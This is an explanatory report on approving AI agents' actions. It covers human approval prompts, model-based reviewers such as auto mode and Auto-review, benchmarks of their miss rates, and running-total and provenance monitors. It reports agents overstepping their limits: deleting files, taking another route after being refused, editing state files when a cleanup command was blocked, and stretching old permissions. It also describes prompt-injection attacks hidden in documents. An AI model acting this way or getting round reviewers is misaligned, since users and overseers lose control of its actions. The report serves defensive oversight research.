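To some extent, people do pay more attention to riskier requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 98.1% were more willing to allow read-only access. Most respondents would never give an agent sensitive data, but they can only act on that if the prompt makes clear that a file contains some.

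In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including 83 about weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Missing or ineffective user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Some reports fall into both groups.

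People rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often approval fails. But the two groups need different remedies, because better prompts won't help users who have turned them off, and users whose prompts leave out the dangerous part can't catch it by paying closer attention.

Security warnings had similar problems long before agents. Salerno and colleagues cite research on browser warnings and other security messages, which found that people can become less attentive to messages they see repeatedly and that presentation affects how they respond.

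### What a better screen changes

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much presentation matters for agents. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look right, so the approver can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

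Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
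| The same facts, organised around a statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice scenario, the last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen didn't label this as a violation, so the volunteer still had to check it against the original instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the consequence statement worked better than the log. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the statement and 39 of 120 with the log. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

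Decisions also took about 17 seconds longer with the consequence screen than with the plain prompt. That adds less than six minutes a day for a support worker who approves 20 refunds, but nearly an hour for a developer who answers 200 prompts. The developer would probably stop reading, so a detailed screen works best when prompts are few.

The volunteers saw accurate statements of the consequences. In real use, monitoring software has to work out the consequences, and the approver won't see any it misses.

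More information can also make people more confident without improving their judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong, and its prominent green checkmarks may have contributed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked an agent's work by running tests and inspecting outputs, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. An approver's confidence is therefore a poor sign that a review worked.

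### When people write the rules themselves

Standing rules could spare people many of these prompts. Yan tested them in August 2026 with 113 people without a professional software background. Each person supervised an agent through the same 18 actions in a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

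One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

The people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while those who wrote rules blocked about 40%. After adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Those who wrote rules also blocked less than the model-assisted group, but that difference wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

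The rules were weak mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. As a result, they were asked to approve 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreach action without stopping any of the assigned work, yet 23 of the 35 participants who wrote rules chose "ask".

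The rule-writers saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for people who judged every action. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but the experiment can't test that. The comparison is also imperfect because the rule-writers saw only the actions their own rules sent to them.

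Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and some may have wanted the help. Approvals that contradicted a rule-writer's own earlier answer are harder to excuse. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had answered "never" to an example of an overreach action was later asked about that action, and in 24 of them the rule-writer approved it.

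The day was a simulation with no real money or data at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment ended. Without them, the gap between rules and per-action approval was 25.0 points, though that comparison includes only 16 rule-writers.

All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company that judges its approval settings by user satisfaction could miss differences in how well those settings protect users.

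### Why the catch rates differ so much

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people in nine scenarios where an attacker had manipulated the agent. In one, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's advice about whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, which is lower than any of the figures above.

| Study | What people had to notice | What they were doing | Share caught |
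|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An agent under an attacker's influence | Finishing a task with the agent's help | 8.6% |
| Anthropic | One dangerous command in a session | Coding, with interruptions for approval | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 unrequested actions out of 18 | Supervising the agent | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 forbidden requests out of 12 | Judging requests | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the screen |

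The lower detection rates come from studies in which people were working on another task. Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?" In the two studies with higher rates, people's only task was to judge the agent's actions.

Bad requests were also much more common in those two studies. A person who has seen several suspicious requests has more reason to expect another than someone who has approved 50 harmless commands.

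The amount of information on the screen probably matters less than these differences in setting. Even with the plainest prompt, which left out the exact arguments, volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught 45.0% of unsafe requests, 31 percentage points more than Anthropic's testers. That gap is slightly larger than the one between the worst and best screens. But the two studies involved different dangers, and neither varied how common unsafe requests were, so it's unclear exactly how much each possible cause contributed to the gap.

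The studies also count different things as a failure. A clearly dangerous command is almost always worth rejecting, but a person might knowingly agree to buy a lounge pass they hadn't asked for.

The shop's support worker is probably closer to the testers than to the volunteers, because bad refunds are rare and customers are waiting, so the assumed 70% looks optimistic. The finance manager, by contrast, has no other task while reviewing a refund, though bad requests are still rare. None of these experiments tested an admin approver in that position.

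### Fewer and better requests

One reason to cut the number of approval prompts is that even a diligent person can't keep reviewing everything agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

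Making an agent's actions reversible means the user can be asked less often without giving up control. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them together. The agent can't make the changes permanent. On 112 routine tasks, the agent needed less input from the user and matched the usual 99% success rate. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review.

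That last review still depends on the user noticing the problem. Holding changes back also can't undo the agent reading a password, so YoloFS requires the user's permission before the agent reads sensitive files. The shop could also require permission before the agent edits customer records.

Limiting what the agent can do may help more than improving people's reactions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

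The prompts that remain should show what the action will do. Most of the 15 production systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* request approval for single commands or calls, so the user has to work out the effect. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) tells users to ask which files or accounts a command touches, whether it can expose a password, and whether anyone can reverse it. Software can provide many of these details before the user has to ask.

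Suppose the support worker tells the agent to send the courier the addresses for today's returns and nothing else. The agent exports too much data and then asks to send the file. A useful approval screen might look like this:

```
You asked:  "Send the courier the addresses for today's
             returns, nothing else."
Action:     email returns.csv to the courier
Effect:     the courier receives 5 customers' addresses
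            and their full order histories
Undo:       not possible after sending
Evidence:   customer export, 10:14 [open]
            returns.csv [open]
```

A prompt with only the "Action" line would look harmless. The "Effect" line shows the problem, and the worker's own words above it make the conflict easy to see. As with refunds, the runtime should fill in these lines from its own records. The "Undo" line is based on Salerno and colleagues' recommendation to use stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

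The links to the evidence are there because the summary could be wrong. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because the warnings made the agent seem open about its risks. They recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and take little effort to check.

The screen should also offer more than one way to refuse. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking and took another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. At the shop, "don't send this file" should still let the agent prepare a corrected one, while "don't contact the courier" should block all contact. Some products let the user explain the limit to the agent in a comment attached to an approval, but the gate still has to enforce it.

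### Approving plans and granting narrow permissions

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one that has more context. The support worker could approve a plan to check the warehouse record, refund the coat and email the customer. The gate can then let those steps run within the plan's limits and hold anything else. Without that check, the agent could depart from the approved plan.

People may still accept an agent's plan too readily. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical task with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, because such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer. But the agent's preference was random,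 so it was no evidence of which option was better. For an important decision, the agent could present the alternatives without recommending one.

A single approval at the start can also become outdated as the work goes on. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. A checkpoint before the first irreversible step would let the worker use what the agent has learned so far when deciding whether to approve it.

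For routine work, Yan suggests turning repeated approvals into a narrow standing rule that the user must confirm. If the support worker keeps approving emails to the courier, the system could offer to allow emails to that address and still ask about new addresses. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so they aren't good evidence of what a person wants. So the system should never create the rule on its own, and the offer should state exactly what the rule would allow.

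Zhong and colleagues give an example of an approval option that is too broad. Codex asked to replace a word in one file, and one of the answers it offered would also have let it use the same editing command later without asking, including on other files. Permission to edit only that file for the rest of the session would have been much safer.

Putting an expiry time on a permission limits the damage from a careless click. The worker could allow emails to the courier about today's returns until the shop closes, and the next day's emails would need a new decision. None of these experiments tested permissions that expire, so they don't show whether people would think harder the second time. If people approve again without thinking, the expiry only adds another prompt.

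The shop can use Anthropic's method to measure how often its own approvers catch bad requests. It could tell staff that it runs such tests, then occasionally show an approver a fake bad request that can't run. If approvers caught 35 of 50 fake requests, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%.

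## Can a model do the approving?

A second model can judge a tool call before it runs, in place of a person. Its attention doesn't decline after 50 prompts, but its information about the user's wishes is limited to what it can read, and it has no authority of its own. Most of the evidence comes from the review systems of two coding agents: auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex.

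### How auto mode sorts a call

Auto mode sends only some calls to a model. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, a call passes through up to three tiers:

1. Fixed rules. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run at once. So do calls that match the user's own narrow "allow" rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
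2. Edits inside the project. The agent can change files in the project folder freely, since the user can inspect the changes later with version control.
3. The classifier. A separate model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, it gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer determines whether the call is blocked. Most calls clear the first stage, so the slower second stage adds little overhead.

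The classifier's instructions contain rules for what to block, exceptions to those rules, and guidance on reading the user's intent. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a change.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could argue for a bad call by claiming, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes tool results, which is where hostile instructions usually enter. At the shop, a customer's email claiming that finance had approved a refund would reach the agent but not a classifier like this.

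Because of this restriction, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. But when Anthropic added the agent's text and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. With tool calls alone, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate program scans them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack. Auto mode also reviews the instructions an agent gives to a helper agent. Without that step, the helper's reviewer would treat those instructions as the user's own words.

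Anthropic's current documentation lists further inputs to the classifier, including the project's written instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, auto mode checks what would be lost and passes the result to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

### After a block

The agent can continue after a single block, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary approval prompts again. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the next action.

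Unattended runs have no user to prompt. In March, Claude Code ended these runs when they reached the limit. Under the current rules, it blocks the action but lets the agent keep working, so the agent can keep looking for a way around the block. This makes the limit much weaker in unattended runs. If the classifier returns no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

### The first results

Anthropic's March results came from three sets of actions:

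| Test set | Error measured | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

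In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Jing found the same confusion between a request and an approval in models that had the rule in their prompt.

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% can still produce more false alarms than correct blocks. If 10 of 10,000 calls are overreach, the classifier would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 ordinary calls, so only one block in six would be justified. It therefore matters that the agent can continue after a block.

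### The August tests

Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 planted dangerous commands in the study where testers caught 13.6%, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Adding those testers as a second check would therefore have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

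Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged and don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

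Two outside organisations tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks and inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that succeeded, and Apollo then tested it on a hidden set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. On that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to make the changes, so the improvement on the hidden set is better evidence.

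Anthropic commissioned the second evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without auto mode. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the reviewer adds.

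The attackers had also optimised their scenarios against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer ones. Willison (2026) doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack hidden in a software package whose set-up instructions look routine. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that later in August a researcher named Rehberger reported getting past auto mode in small trials.

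### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks the user before doing anything outside it. Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

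This reviewer gets more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it usually receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can make read-only checks. It can therefore look up who owns a file, but hostile text in a tool result can reach it too.

In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests it received. Users had approved these requests, so the figure shows that Auto-review rarely blocks what users allow, not that the approvals were right. It also denied 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. The 99.3% figure covers only three kinds of attack. It drops to 90.2% when the other kinds, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses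 too minor to block.

The Trajectory Labs evaluation is newer and comes from outside OpenAI, though a competitor paid for it. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer clearly helped here. OpenAI released another version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, and that version might perform differently.

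A model reviewer helps only when it is turned on. After reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that this happened most often when the model had full access and ran without the sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Much higher miss rates on unclear requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that have a clear goal but don't fully specify which items the agent may touch. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks in which a user asks an agent to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up files or branches. An answer key lists the permitted items.

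The agents made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those outside the permitted set (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Part of the problem was that edits to project files skipped the classifier, and these made up more than a third of the changes. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, for example, agents got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it let through 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

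*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November retest that used newer versions and added two competitors. Auto mode missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), Codex's reviewer missed 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, so the percentages can't be used to rank the products. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

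These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the bad actions were of different kinds:

| Test of auto mode | Who ran it | What made an action bad | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overreach, March | Anthropic | An employee refused it, or someone flagged it later | 17% |
| Planted commands, August | Anthropic, through a research vendor | It was clearly dangerous | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks, after changes | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | An attacker had designed it to do harm | 7% |
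| AmPermBench, April | Ji and colleagues | It went beyond a limit the user might not have stated | 81.0% |
| AmPermBench, November | Yang and colleagues | The same | 54% |

Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions in their test broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer. A careful person without the answer key might have approved the same deletion.

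Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limit, such as allowing deletion only of Alex's files for one component in the development area. On the same recorded actions, the three reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer permitted actions. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no forbidden actions, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. The added sentences were complete because they came from the answer key, but a real user's instructions may not be.

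A stronger reviewing model didn't reliably help when the limit was missing. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 with a stronger model, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the new model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all the second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

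Once the limit was clear, the lack of tool results affected reviewers' decisions. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier look-up. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, reviewers missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results therefore has a measurable downside. The test had no hostile text in those results, so it doesn't show whether protection against such text outweighs that downside. The runtime could reduce this trade-off by fetching the owner's name itself and passing only that to the reviewer.

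Codex's reviewer had a different weakness. Even with the limit stated, it approved 16 of 30 forbidden actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium-risk. Nearly all of its explanations for these approvals mentioned that the action was small, contained or reversible. A low risk of damage is a reason not to bother the user only if the action is already permitted.

### Must a person decide?

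In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, published in May 2026, Wang, Li and Tian argue that people are indispensable to these decisions. They give five reasons:

- A request is too imprecise to serve as the standard for judging every later action.
- Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so a better model can't supply it.
- An attacker who can deceive the agent may be able to deceive the model that reviews it.
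- A rule the user writes is more reliable than a model's guess at what the user wants.
- All 21 production systems they surveyed kept people involved, through approvals, written policies or limits on what the agent can reach. None relied on a model to check actions against the user's request.

The last reason has become less convincing. The survey only runs to April 2026 and doesn't list auto mode among Claude Code's mechanisms. Auto mode checks actions against the user's request and has since become the default in most Claude Code sessions. The survey also counted which controls companies offered, which can't show whether those controls worked. Wang, Li and Tian themselves call current approval prompts broken and describe users as "OK-button machines".

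Restricting what the classifier reads partly addresses the third reason, since text that fools the agent doesn't reach the classifier directly. An attacker can still try to steer the agent towards a harmful call that looks ordinary.

The first two reasons hold up better. Many requests in AmPermBench lack the limit needed to judge the action, and better models didn't reliably make up for it. It helped when a person stated the limit beforehand, but that is different from a person approving each call. Someone has to decide whose files the agent may delete, but that person may not be good at checking 200 commands against that decision.

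Anthropic's comparison concerns that second job. Its testers had to recognise a clearly dangerous command, which takes attention but no private knowledge, and the classifier was far better at this than they were. Anthropic doesn't claim that the classifier can replace all human review, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Wang, Li and Tian's position is closer to Anthropic's than it first appears, since they would let models filter out clearly safe and clearly dangerous actions.

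Auto mode is supposed to block an action when the user's consent is uncertain, so that the agent asks the user. In AmPermBench, however, it often approved such actions because the request gave no sign that a limit was missing. A user asked about the same action would know whose files they meant, but might click "approve" without checking. Nobody has yet tested how the people who wrote the requests would judge those actions. The nearest evidence is the catch rate of about 60% in Yan's experiment, where people had no other work to do.

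This is a reason for the shop's agent to ask for missing limits at the start. If the support worker writes "refund the torn coats", the agent can ask which orders they mean. An automated reviewer can then check each refund against the answer.

### What a reviewer can't supply

OpenAI's documentation calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer handles approval requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, and the agent's other limits stay the same. If the support worker turns on such a reviewer, they delegate only the approvals they were entitled to give, which don't include those that need the finance manager's authority.

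A reviewer that looks for the user's consent can also accept that consent too readily. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, put the instruction for each tested call in the user's message, and auto mode allowed every call. That is reasonable when the user owns the files. But at the shop, a dishonest worker with no right to approve the refund could type "refund $1,200 on order 2207", and this kind of reviewer would treat the message as clear consent.

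Claude Code keeps some decisions away from the classifier for this reason. It prompts a person directly when an organisation has set an outside tool to ask for approval, in sessions where that setting applies, or when a tool's maker requires the user to respond. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier never receives these calls, so it can't approve them. The person who answers may still be the user, so an admin approval would also need the identity checks described earlier.

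Some actions should stay forbidden even if the user asks for them. Anthropic's configuration guide ranks the classifier's rules in this order:

1. A "hard deny" rule blocks the action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending private data outside.
2. A "soft deny" rule blocks the action unless an exception or the user's explicit request applies.
3. An "allow" rule makes an exception to a soft denial.
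4. A user's request can lift a remaining soft denial if it names the exact action. "Force-push this branch" counts, and "clean up the repo" doesn't.

A developer's own "allow" rule can therefore override an organisation's soft denial. Even a hard denial is a sentence that the classifier model has to interpret, so it blocks an action only if the classifier recognises that the rule applies. A limit the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker still. The classifier applies it, but compaction can remove the instruction.

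An organisation can block actions most firmly with ordinary permission rules in its managed settings. Claude Code applies these rules before it consults the classifier, which can't override them. However, a rule blocks only the commands its wording matches. A rule that matches commands beginning with "git push" misses the same command with an option inserted between "git" and "push".

At the shop, the runtime should block calls that are always denied and send refunds above $200 to finance before it consults an automated reviewer. The reviewer can then approve or reject smaller refunds in place of the support worker. It can also flag a suspicious $1,200 refund for finance, but its approval isn't enough to release a refund that large.

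## What harm can still come from permitted actions?

An approver, whether a person or a model, usually judges one call at a time, but calls that are each permitted can still cause harm together. A rule or an approval can also remain in force after the situation it was meant for has passed.

### Ten refunds of $150

Suppose a customer falsely claims that ten orders arrived damaged, and the agent proposes ten refunds of $150. Each is below the $200 limit, so the gate sends it to the support worker, who approves it. The shop pays out $1,500 without a request reaching the finance manager, who would have had to approve a single refund of that size.

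Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls a rule like the $200 limit stateless, because the request contains everything the rule needs. A limit on a running total is stateful, since the gate also has to know what the shop has already paid. The shop could add three such limits on what the support desk can refund without finance:

- $300 per customer in any 30 days
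- $1,000 per support worker in any 24 hours
- $1,200 for the whole desk in any 24 hours

Before each refund, the gate checks all three totals:

already paid + reserved for pending refunds + this refund ≤ limit

A refund that would break any of them goes to the finance manager, however small it is.

| Ten refunds of $150 in one day | With the $200 limit alone | With running totals |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, one worker | The worker decides all ten | Finance decides from the third |
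| Ten customers, one worker | The worker decides all ten | Finance decides from the seventh |
| Ten customers, two workers with five refunds each | The workers decide all ten | Finance decides from the ninth |

A faulty batch of coats would exceed the same limits, so finance will also see some legitimate refunds. The customer's total should include every refund, but the worker and desk totals should leave out those that finance has approved. If the choir's $1,200 refund counted towards the worker's total, every other refund that worker handled that day would go to finance.

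To apply these limits, the runtime needs a record of each refund's customer, order, worker, approver, amount, time and status (reserved, sent, failed or unknown). These records belong in a database because the agent starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier refunds. The agent should not be able to edit that database.

A total that resets at midnight would let a worker approve $900 at 11:50 p.m. and another $900 twenty minutes later. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. Peng's design takes the time from the system that holds the records, so the agent can't supply a false one.

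A refund with an unknown outcome should count as paid in the running total until someone checks it. Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout, an agent may split the request in two or switch to another tool. A check for duplicate requests wouldn't recognise the new attempt, but the running total would still include the first one.

The gate should also reserve the money when it checks the total, as in Saha's draft. Peng tested this with 256 transfers competing for a budget that had room for 50. About 80 transfers went through when the software read the total, made its decision and only later updated it. When the software locked the total before checking it and kept it locked until the payment, exactly 50 went through.

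A spending limit in an existing product may protect only the total that the product itself tracks. In Peng's simulation of a purchasing department, which used scripts instead of live models, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit kept the agents' daily running costs within the limit in every run. But on average, 12.6 of the 71.6 purchases it completed per run relied on a decision about the team's budget or stock that was no longer valid.

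### Where the data came from

Running totals don't help when the harm depends on what a file contains. In the invoice example that Hossain and colleagues used to test approval screens, the user wants the auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send report.csv, which contains raw invoice rows. The auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the call itself looks wrong.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that can catch this. It records the calls that the agent actually makes and ignores the agent's own account of them. Whenever a tool creates or copies a file, the monitor links the result to the files it came from. A new file inherits the ancestry of all its inputs:

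ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input k)

Renaming report.csv to totals.csv therefore wouldn't hide the invoice rows. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out what the action would do, given the file's history, and compares that with the user's restriction. It returns one of three answers:

- Unknown: the record is too incomplete to judge the action.
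- Violation: the action would break the restriction.
- Allowed: the record is complete and the action breaks no restriction.

The monitor checks for gaps first, so a missing record never counts as permission.

The monitor can't judge a file only by whether it came from the raw invoices, because the totals that the auditor should receive come from them too. It also has to consider how the agent made the file, since the agent may add up the rows but not copy them.

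### How well the monitor worked

In a test of 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction, the monitor detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 38 of the 40 violations that were evident from the call itself, and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. On 120 legitimate actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. The cases were scripted variants of 24 attack templates, so they provide much less evidence than 120 independent tests would.

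Hossain and colleagues also had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, carry out tasks with and without the monitor. The software approved every action without the monitor but blocked every violation and every unknown with it.

| Out of 120 runs | Approve everything | Block violations and unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, unsafe effects in attacks | 52 (43.3%) | 6 (5.0%) |
| Llama, legitimate tasks completed | 104 (86.7%) | 100 (83.3%) |
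| Qwen, unsafe effects in attacks | 58 (48.3%) | 7 (5.8%) |
| Qwen, legitimate tasks completed | 110 (91.7%) | 106 (88.3%) |

A stronger agent might follow fewer malicious instructions, so the monitor would have less harm to prevent. With the monitor, each model completed four fewer tasks out of 120, and the median check took 24 milliseconds.

Much of the monitor's benefit comes from tracking earlier steps. Without the links between files, it caught 48 of the 80 violations that depended on those steps, and without its running record of the steps, it caught 16. Without the user's own restriction, it could only look for sensitive actions in general. It then caught 30 of the 80, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120.

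In tests, attacks designed to get around the monitor cut its catch rate on these violations from 86.2% to 75.0%. When part of the record was missing, the rate fell to 63.8%, and the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks because the software blocked so many unknown cases. Many companies would have incomplete records too, since some of their tools run on other firms' servers and report little about what they do. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

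Files are also easier to trace than text a model has read. Once the invoice rows are in the conversation, the agent could retype them into an email without copying any file. A cautious monitor would have to treat everything the agent writes afterwards as possibly derived from the rows, which would raise many more false alarms. The shop could avoid some of this by calculating the totals with ordinary software, so that the agent never reads the rows.

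### Standing rules that widen

A standing rule can end up permitting more than its author intended, even if nobody edits it. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The protection stayed off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

An agent may treat an old permission as lasting longer or covering more than it does, even though the user has granted nothing new. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, calls this the overextension of delegated authority. In 28 of 44 such incidents, agents used access from an earlier task for activities that the original permission didn't cover. The risk is greater with agents that keep their memory and settings between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, found ways to grant and check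 permissions, but almost none to withdraw them or let them expire.

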